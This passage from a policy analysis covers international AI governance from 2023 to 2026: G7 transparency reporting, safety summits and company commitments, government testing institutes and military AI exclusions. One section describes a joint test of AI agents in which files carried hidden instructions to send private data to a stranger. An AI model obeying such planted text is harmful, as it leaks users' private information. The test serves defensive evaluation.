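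Nine of the 31 organisations were French, and no French organisation had used the first version. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, which probably explains some of the increase. The new participants include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. The OECD (2026) announced at the launch that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, but fewer than half of those it named had reported by the end of November.

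The table shows the position of some leading model developers.

| Developer | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0, by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Probably reported (one American entry has no name) |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Pledged, but no report yet |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged, but no report yet |
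| Meta, xAI | No report | No report |
| Chinese developers | No report; China not eligible | No report; China not eligible |

Google is also missing from the 2025 entry in the register, although the OECD (2025) listed it among the first-round respondents. The absentees include Meta, Mistral and the Chinese companies, which are among the best-known publishers of open-weight models. A report from one of them would be especially useful, because testing before release matters most when a model cannot be withdrawn afterwards.

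Governments can support the Hiroshima AI Process by joining its Friends Group, which Japan started in May 2024. The group had 69 member countries plus the EU by August 2026, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). This extends the process far beyond the G7, but members only support the spirit of the Hiroshima texts and take on no obligation to regulate developers. A parallel Partners Community of companies and international organisations had 52 members in October. The OECD announced the pilot of the revised questionnaire at the Friends Group's second in-person meeting in March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

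### OpenAI's answer on weapons and cyberattacks

In April 2025, a government official in a Friends Group country could have consulted OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) to find out whether the company's models could help someone make a biological weapon. The first relevant passage is in the answer on how OpenAI classifies risks. It describes a scorecard from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks before OpenAI can deploy a model that scores "High" for capability, or further develop one that scores "Critical".

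In its next answer, on testing, OpenAI says that before deployment it evaluates "dual-use capabilities, including chemical, biological, cybersecurity, and model autonomy risks" through internal tests, red-teaming and outside collaborators. As an example of red-teaming, it reports that more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, examined GPT-4o before its launch. It also names the American and British government institutes and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo, as outside assessors.

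OpenAI sensibly cautions that its risk scores may need continuing validation, because fine-tuning can change how a system behaves. Asked how it works with others on systemic risks, the company mentions its research on measuring CBRN risks and the voluntary testing agreements it signed with the two government institutes in August 2024.

In its answers, OpenAI says that it runs biological and cyber tests, that outsiders take part, and that it has two levels at which stronger safeguards become necessary. This matches much of what the code recommends. But the answers include no model scores or biological test results, and they don't define how much risk remains once safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced it. The figures on GPT-4o's testers show how varied the group was but give little indication of how many knew any virology. For results, OpenAI refers readers to its system cards, the reports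 it publishes alongside its models.

On the same day, Anthropic took another approach in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), answering nearly every question by referring readers to a section of its own Transparency Hub. Its answer on protecting weights and detecting insider threats is a single sentence of this kind. In one of the few substantive answers, on incidents, Anthropic writes that, as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, it has signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities specific to frontier AI.

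Anthropic's hub may well have contained more detail than OpenAI's paragraphs. But the OECD's copy only refers readers to the hub, which Anthropic can edit at any time, so it doesn't preserve the claims Anthropic was making in April 2025.

### What the analyses found

The OECD's review of the first 20 reports, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, was fairly positive. Its summary notes that developers of highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, as several of them had also promised to do at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Larger technology companies concentrated more on systemic risks and had more advanced evaluation methods. Several participants found that preparing a report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. They strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. That is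 a reasonable concern, since a company that admits to a weak safeguard would look worse than one that keeps quiet about it. But ranking is also one of the few forms of outside pressure that a voluntary system could apply.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on a model. Some wrote as developers and others as deployers. These differences make it hard to compare one company's biological testing with another's, even when both have described it honestly.

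Most organisations also failed to separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something but not how. They also noticed that developers under heavy public scrutiny, with plenty of staff to write detailed answers, sometimes gave less detail than smaller companies and relied on documents they had published elsewhere. This is especially unhelpful for dual-use risk, because the companies with the most dangerous capabilities to report are sometimes the ones that gave less detail.

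The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) recommends the framework partly because its design is flexible and non-binding. A strict template might have kept many organisations away. But even with the flexible format, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted a report in the first round.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* deals with some of these complaints. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy other companies' systems, so they can concentrate on the questions that apply to them. Tick boxes replace many of the open questions, and respondents can name the testing tools they use from an OECD catalogue. The OECD also updated the framework to take account of AI agents. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, which gave instructions for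 the pilot, estimated that the pilot form would take three to four hours to fill in.

Checkbox answers are easier to compare than written ones, but they give even less detail about what a test found. Bogen and colleagues had recommended adding quantitative measures and details of any independent audit, including who carried it out and what they found. An audit would help most with dual-use risks, because an auditor under a confidentiality agreement could examine biological test results that a company should not publish. The OECD still warns on its website that it does not verify submissions.

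The OECD designed version 2.0 particularly for small and medium-sized companies. That makes sense if the purpose is to spread good practice through the economy, but it does little about the most serious CBRN and cyber risks. At any given time, those risks come mainly from the few companies building the most capable models, and those companies did not need a shorter form.

### Canada's presidency and the emphasis on adoption

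Interest in small companies had already become prominent under Canada's 2025 presidency. At Kananaskis on 17 June, the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. According to the CAIDP timeline, it launched an AI Adoption Roadmap with a section on trust based on the Hiroshima process. The statement was agreed by the leaders, unlike the chair's summary from the same summit.

In October the G7 Cyber Expert Group, made up of cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, published a statement on AI and cybersecurity that dealt with risks to the financial system. The group described how AI can help both attackers and defenders, but set no new rules for banks or AI developers.

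The G7 industry, digital and technology ministers (2025) met in Montréal on 9 December and adopted a declaration. Much of its AI section, headed "Artificial Intelligence for Growth", describes help for businesses: a blueprint for adopting AI in small companies, a toolkit for using it responsibly and support for training workers. The ministers had also set up a G7 AI Network to share tools and ideas for using AI in government. In one paragraph on trust, they "recognize the role" of the reporting framework and note the interest in its continued uptake. They also encouraged the OECD to provide guidance to help readers understand the published reports, which suggests that the ministers had heard complaints like those of Bogen and colleagues.

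Some critics see a shift from safety to adoption in these texts. On dual-use risk, a comparison of the 2023 code with the Montréal declaration largely supports them. The code lists CBRN weapons first among its risks and offensive cyber capabilities second. The Montréal declaration mentions neither and does not discuss the misuse of AI models. The ministers praised open-source AI for spreading knowledge and supporting growth, but did not mention any risk in publishing a model's weights.

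A good part of the declaration covers security, including semiconductor supplies, connected devices, the protection of sensitive research and the screening of foreign investment. The ministers were mostly concerned with keeping technology available to G7 economies and with foreign governments or companies acquiring it improperly. The declaration does not address what an ordinary user might do with a model.

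The G7 did not abandon its earlier work, and the criticism goes too far if it implies otherwise. The ministers repealed nothing and explicitly backed the reporting framework, which had begun operating only that February. The earlier texts covered more than safety. The code's ninth action encourages developers to use AI against climate change, disease and poor education, and its introduction mentions seizing the technology's benefits. The code is also meant for a different audience, developers of the most advanced systems, whereas the Montréal declaration is largely about companies that want to use AI.

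The G7 had called the code a "living document" to be reviewed as the technology changed, but the Montréal ministers did not revise it at their meeting. Its wording on CBRN and cyber risks had not changed since October 2023, although the models had become far more capable. Digital ministers returned to both risks in a chair's statement in October 2026.

### Would adoption and a common report improve safety?

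Defenders of the G7's approach reply that adoption depends on trust. Businesses hesitate to use systems they do not understand, so a company that explains its safeguards is more likely to sell its product. IT-Online reported that Yasushi Masaki, a deputy head of the OECD, made this argument at the launch of version 2.0 and expected greater transparency to contribute to adoption. Bogen and colleagues also think the reports can help business customers compare suppliers.

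The argument works better for some risks than others. A hospital buying an AI system wants to know whether it makes mistakes or leaks patient records, because the hospital and its patients would suffer the consequences. It matters greatly to the public whether a stranger could use the same model to design a toxin, but this hardly affects the hospital's choice of supplier. Customers are therefore unlikely to pay developers much extra for safeguards against CBRN misuse. Governments could strengthen the incentive by considering good reports when they award contracts, as Bogen and colleagues suggest, though they would need a way to tell whether a report was true.

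A common report also helps national rules fit together. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as "intentional overlap and consistency between rules". It describes companies that face so many laws, standards and codes that they are unsure which to follow. If regulators in Tokyo, Ottawa and Brussels accepted similar information, a developer could document its biological testing once, and a small regulator could use evidence that it lacked the staff to demand separately.

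So far there is more evidence of companies aligning with EU law than of governments aligning with the G7 report. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) found that respondents emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. The OECD warns participants that a report "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", so for now it is an extra document for them to write. The Friends Group's plan for 2026 includes a study of how the framework could fit with national systems. The study's three volunteers are Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, according to the ministry's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*.

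Supporters of the framework also cite the internet as a precedent. According to an article published by the OECD, bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, began with voluntary coordination, and their work gradually became a shared point of reference. This shows that voluntary arrangements can last and spread. But internet standards had an advantage that the Hiroshima framework lacks, because computers must follow common protocols to exchange data with each other. Meta and xAI can offer their models around the world without filing a report.

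## AI summits and government testing institutes, 2023 to 2026

A series of AI summits brought in some of the countries and companies that the Hiroshima process had missed. China signed the declaration from the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Meta and xAI, which have filed no Hiroshima reports, signed safety commitments at the second summit, in Seoul. Over the same period, governments set up institutes to test AI models so that they would not have to rely entirely on what developers chose to report.

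### What governments signed

None of the summit texts is legally binding. The table shows who endorsed them.

| Text | Endorsed by | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
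| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and regional blocs | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments that endorsed it were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and limit harmful capabilities, in particular to prevent misuse. They set no threshold for a dangerous capability and accepted that national approaches "may differ". Still, the United States and China both endorsed this description of the risk, which could not happen in a G7 text because China is not a member.

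China took part in the summit but not in its work on testing. On the second day, Britain issued a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), about bringing governments and developers together. It lists leaders from ten countries and the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but no Chinese participants. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later.

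*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration but did not rule out taking part in future. According to the UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese representatives joined the ministers' discussions in person. China did not sign the Ministerial Statement either, and the announcement gave no reason.

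The Ministerial Statement contains the most specific wording on weapons in the series. Ministers agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. The text, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), does not mention cyberattacks. It also leaves "meaningfully" undefined, so it is unclear how much help would count. A model that can correct a novice's failed experiment gives far more help than one that saves an expert a week of reading. The ministers planned to work out the threshold with companies and academics, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

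The Paris statement of February 2025 was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and set no such line. (A Paris meeting in November 2026 produced a separate text.) Britain refused to sign. A spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in the same report, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that it was hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with.

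The United States declined to explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President Vance told the summit that he was "not here to talk about AI safety". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* notes that several other countries from the Bletchley process also stayed out. Britain apparently wanted more on security and the United States wanted less international governance, so a redraft that satisfied one might not have satisfied the other.

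Both countries endorsed the declaration in New Delhi a year later, as did China, Russia and Iran. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 endorsers, and the Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), reported 91 by March. The declaration is mostly about access to AI, skills, science and energy use. On security, the signatories agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or misuse.

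Signing this text committed the United States to very little. On 20 February Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser leading the US delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he also recalled Vance's attempt in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The summits had regained US support and kept China's, but probably only because the text no longer contained anything on dual-use risk for either to reject.

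### The Seoul commitments

Companies promised more than governments did at the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, including Zhipu of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, its own policy on severe risks, before the Paris summit.

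A company following the commitments starts with outcomes it would find intolerable, such as an untrained person making a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. The likelihood of such an outcome is hard to measure, so the company usually sets a capability threshold, meaning a capability that would make the outcome much more likely, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory steps that normally need an expert. The company tests the model before release and, where appropriate, during training. If the model reaches the threshold, the company follows a procedure it wrote in advance, which might involve blocking certain biological answers and guarding the weights more closely. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

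The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that capability thresholds have become the most common kind for biological risk because they track risk better than thresholds based on computing power and are easier to measure than risk itself. However, someone must still judge how a test score relates to a real attack.

The companies make that judgement themselves. Under the commitments they should take advice on thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate", but no government has to approve the result. They may also change their frameworks if they publish the reasons. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision helps a policy keep up with the models, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to a promise,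 because the wording may have changed by the time a model reaches the relevant threshold.

In late 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, showed that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Six had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the UAE, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on its own devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken their commitment. The Seoul process thus produced public safety policies from Meta and xAI, which the Hiroshima questionnaire had not reached, but not from Mistral or the Chinese developers of open-weight models.

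*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues say may be natural in a young field, since the standards they applied come from industries with decades of practice. More seriously, they found that many commitments are too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The signatories had agreed in Seoul that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

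*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley, cites a study that found companies had an uneven record of keeping earlier voluntary promises. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. Securing weights matters more for dual-use risk, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the assessment, welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

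### The International Network

Ten countries and the EU also signed a Statement of Intent in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network of government institutes to carry out this work. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but did not become members of the network. Kenya joined instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) noted that China was absent even though it had attended the Bletchley summit.

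The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced findings from a first joint test, a joint statement on risk assessment, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content.

A year later the members removed "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a refocusing on measurement and calls public trust vital to AI adoption. The announcement came out on 9 December 2025, possibly by coincidence the same day that G7 ministers adopted their growth-oriented declaration in Montréal.

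The members still seem interested in dangerous capabilities after the change of name. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026 they completed their first best-practice guide, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's best performance. This last step matters for dual-use testing because a dangerous model can look safe if the test doesn't reveal all it can do. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, also describes a Canadian paper on what evaluators should disclose. The Canadians argue for as much openness as possible, but would withhold CBRN and cyber test data, which could help an attacker or leak into a model's training.

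### A joint test of AI agents

The network's third joint test, in 2025, examined agents, which are models that can use software tools and carry out multi-step tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cyberattacks.

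Singapore's strand had 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. The participants took most of them from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. The institutes then translated the English tasks into eight languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. They tested two unnamed models, a larger one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved if an agent agreed to send it to a criminal.

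Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, and it passed only if it refused. Others were harmless requests with a trap. In some, a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. In another, the user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one tweet contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask what to do. Refusing a harmless task outright counted as a failure, so a model could not score well by refusing everything.

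Human annotators and two other models marked each attempt. The institutes recorded how often a model and a human disagreed on whether the agent had passed, because human marking is slow and governments want to know when they can automate it. In the previous exercise, the institutes had used only one model as a judge.

Seah and colleagues focus more on how to run such tests than on the scores. Translating a task was fairly simple, but its tools were harder to translate because the institutes had to decide which parts of the code a programmer in that country would write in the local language. The exercise also showed that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is trying to trick them. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes then examined this problem using 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*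 (2026).

The fraud and leakage strand of the third joint testing exercise gave governments little information about biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The cyber strand was more relevant to those risks, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States, home to most of the leading developers, was the only network member that did not take part in the exercise.

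### Access, and what happens without it

Most of the institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should, "as appropriate", give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details that they cannot publish. The Statement of Intent encourages governments to share information about models with each other but gives no institute a right to see a model. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because the AI Act gives it legal powers over general-purpose models.

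Developers also decide what kind of access evaluators get. An evaluator who can only send questions and read answers may miss problems that would show up in the model's internal workings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) cites research finding that this kind of access is too limited for many rigorous audits.

Britain learned early that it could do little when companies held back. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let its new institute test models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The magazine asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

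The institute could still have tested those models after release, using the same service as any customer. A warning at that point could prompt a developer to add safeguards but could not delay the launch. An institute can download an open-weight model and examine it as closely as it likes without asking permission, but only after the model is public.

### Capacity or dependence?

British ministers told Parliament in their report on the Bletchley summit that the new institute would build the public sector's own ability to test AI, and there is good evidence that it did. By 2026 the institute was running leading models against simulated company networks that it controlled. Singapore had organised tests in nine languages, and its institute and South Korea's could design a follow-up study by themselves. Few governments had anything comparable in 2023. Without staff who have such expertise, a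 regulator with full legal powers could demand a model but would have little idea how to test it.

Adan and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give an institute authority over it. In their view, an independent evaluator must be free to choose its methods and publish its findings, be able to run and repeat the tests, and have the resources to continue. They examined each member's documented role in the three joint tests and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from annotating results to designing tasks, and its staff are credited as co-authors, but there is no record of it running a model. The study relies on published documents, so it could miss undocumented work. Even so, it suggests that the network has built capacity mainly in a few wealthy members.

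Adan and colleagues also draw on research about academics who depend on technology companies for computing power or data, and who may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. The pressure may be weaker on a government institute, since it has more standing than a university laboratory and developers benefit from its approval. But any such pressure would be hard to detect from outside, because an institute could publish all its results and still have chosen less demanding tests, or agreed to a narrower scope, to keep a developer willing to cooperate.

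The claim that institutes depend on developers is therefore strongest for closed models before release, when a government would most want to know about a new biological or cyber capability. It is weaker for published models, which a well-equipped institute can study without permission. Legal powers of access would deal with much of the problem in a developer's home country. They would not help Kenya, which would still need the computing power and staff to run the tests, and they would not give any member of the network access to a closed model in China.

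## Military AI, excluded from civilian rules

The Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and the joint tests of AI agents mostly concern what civilians might do with a model, or what a model might do unprompted. None of them sets rules for an army that adopts the same model. European lawmakers deliberately excluded military users from two binding texts they wrote in 2024.

### The wording of the two exclusions

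Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified and whatever kind of organisation is involved, so a private contractor that runs a targeting system for an army is also exempt. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

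In the recitals, the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, lawmakers justified the exclusion by noting that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state and give defence policy its own chapter and procedures. They added that public international law was the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI used with lethal force.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, exempts defence more fully than national security in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Article 3 places "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention. A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to its national security activities but may choose to, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. According to the explanatory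 report, the drafters took the defence wording from the organisation's founding statute of 1949, which excludes defence from its remit, and noted that international law still covers military AI.

Both texts thus leave military AI to international law, so the size of the gap depends on what that law requires.

### When a civilian model joins an army

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, the Paris developer that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework. The agreement gives the armed forces and the ministry's departments access to Mistral's general-purpose models, hosted on French infrastructure. Mistral also offers such models to businesses and public offices.

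If the ministry uses one of Mistral's models to build a tool that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets to a commander, the defence contract does not end Mistral's own duties under the AI Act, such as documenting the model, because Mistral also sells the model to civilians. But the Act does not apply to the tool once the ministry puts it into service exclusively for defence, so the ministry has no duty under the Act to keep logs, arrange human oversight or report a serious failure to a regulator. This remains true if the ministry trains the model further on classified material, because the exclusion also covers modified systems.

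Mistral might still have to report a serious incident if the model were powerful enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules. But if the tool runs on closed military servers, the company may never learn of one.

The exclusion ends if the use changes. If the police borrowed the tool to look for suspects, the Act would apply again, and they would have to make sure the tool complied. A developer that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must also comply from the start, although the army's own use remains exempt. It is less clear whether the duties on general-purpose models would apply to a model made only for a defence ministry, because Article 2(3) refers to AI "systems" and the Act regulates those models separately.

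International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, still applies to the commander's tool. It requires armies to attack only military targets, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage they expect, and to take precautions. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have accepted, also requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. But a program that summarises reports and ranks targets is not obviously a weapon, so it can be exempt from civilian rules without undergoing a military review.

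*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that military systems built on civilian models may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions and make it harder to hold a person accountable. The paper finds that existing treaties do not distinguish these systems from older autonomous weapons.

### Where governments discuss military AI

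Governments discuss these problems in several overlapping forums. The table shows where each one stood in early December 2026.

| Forum | Subject | Who takes part | Legal force | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Lethal autonomous weapons | 128 parties, including the US, Russia and China, deciding by consensus | Its protocols bind states that accept them, but none deals specifically with autonomous weapons | Experts will draft "an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, its legal form undecided |
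| UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | The same | All UN members, by majority vote | Recommendations | An October committee vote called for negotiations in the CCW |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | All military uses | All UN members, by majority vote | Recommendations | An October committee vote provided for a "structured dialogue" |
| Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits | All military uses | Governments, companies and researchers, but not Russia | Non-binding | Next summit due in Nairobi in April 2027 |
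| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | All military uses | Nearly 60 states, not including Russia or China | Non-binding | The US has suspended its work on it |

The CCW is a 1980 framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, most recently one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 and set up a group of governmental experts on them in 2016. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that most states in the group supported describing autonomous weapons as ones that can choose and attack a target by themselves once someone has switched them on. The group still could not agree on the definition. States disagreed, for example, over how to describe the human role and whether a weapon had to be "lethal" to count.

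The commander's tool falls outside the talks on that description, because it suggests a target and a person decides whether to attack. Palayer and Bruun call such programs decision support systems, and note that reports of their use in Gaza and Ukraine have helped to widen the debate. The value of the human decision may depend on the time available. An officer who has seconds to review each of several hundred suggestions may do little more than confirm them.

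### What the 2026 review conference decided

The expert group's mandate ran until 2026, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what came next. Governments that wanted a treaty arrived with a good deal of support. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The vote overstates support for a treaty, since an "instrument" need not be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding one or were open to doing so.

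Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks a year. A group of seven countries wanted the draft within a year. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in a working paper that the experts' draft was already a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Løvold, who supports a treaty, traces the changes to the text in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). On Friday afternoon states were still discussing a binding "framework protocol", but that night the treaty's supporters retreated in stages to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was weakened to "negotiate, by consensus,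 an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions. An hour and a half later, states dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only when the drafting ends whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, defended the result as a "significant step forward". His view has some merit, because the group previously had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" and must now produce the instrument itself. But any state can still block the final text. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding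 rules.

### A treaty, or the law that already exists

The two sides agree on more than the result in Geneva suggests. The expert group accepted years ago that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. No state in the 2024 talks disputed that a weapon is illegal if it cannot comply with that law. Most states, though not Russia, also considered a weapon illegal if nobody can reasonably anticipate or control its effects.

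They disagree on whether to turn these general duties into specific limits. New Zealand, Pakistan, Palestine and the ICRC were among those arguing that armies should use autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, and only against objects, not people. Germany, Israel and Britain opposed such fixed limits because compliance depends on the circumstances. For example, both sides could accept using a drone in an empty desert to find and attack military radars without further orders. Near a town, the first approach would forbid this in advance, while the second would leave the commander to judge the likely harm to civilians.

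A second disagreement is over whether a weapon's behaviour must be explainable. Austria, Mexico, Pakistan and the ICRC held that a weapon breaks humanitarian law if nobody can explain its behaviour or trace it to a responsible person. The United States replied that the law requires lawful conduct, and that others were confusing this with particular ways of achieving it. In its view, a weapon that reliably hits only military targets could be lawful even if its designers could not explain each choice. Pakistan answered that the requirement had a basis in existing law, but that governments had never before had to think about it, since a court can question a human soldier.

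Supporters of a treaty are concerned with more than compliance. In 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding instrument by the end of 2026 and described machines that target humans as "a moral line that must not be crossed". More accurate weapons would not resolve that objection. Guterres and the ICRC's president renewed their appeal in August 2026, warning that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

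Russia has maintained that existing law governs these weapons and that states must balance humanitarian concerns against their defence interests. It also wants an agreed definition before any discussion of regulation. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Both governments have practical reasons to be cautious, since a fixed limit may rule out a use that turns out to spare civilians, and an adversary may ignore the limit.

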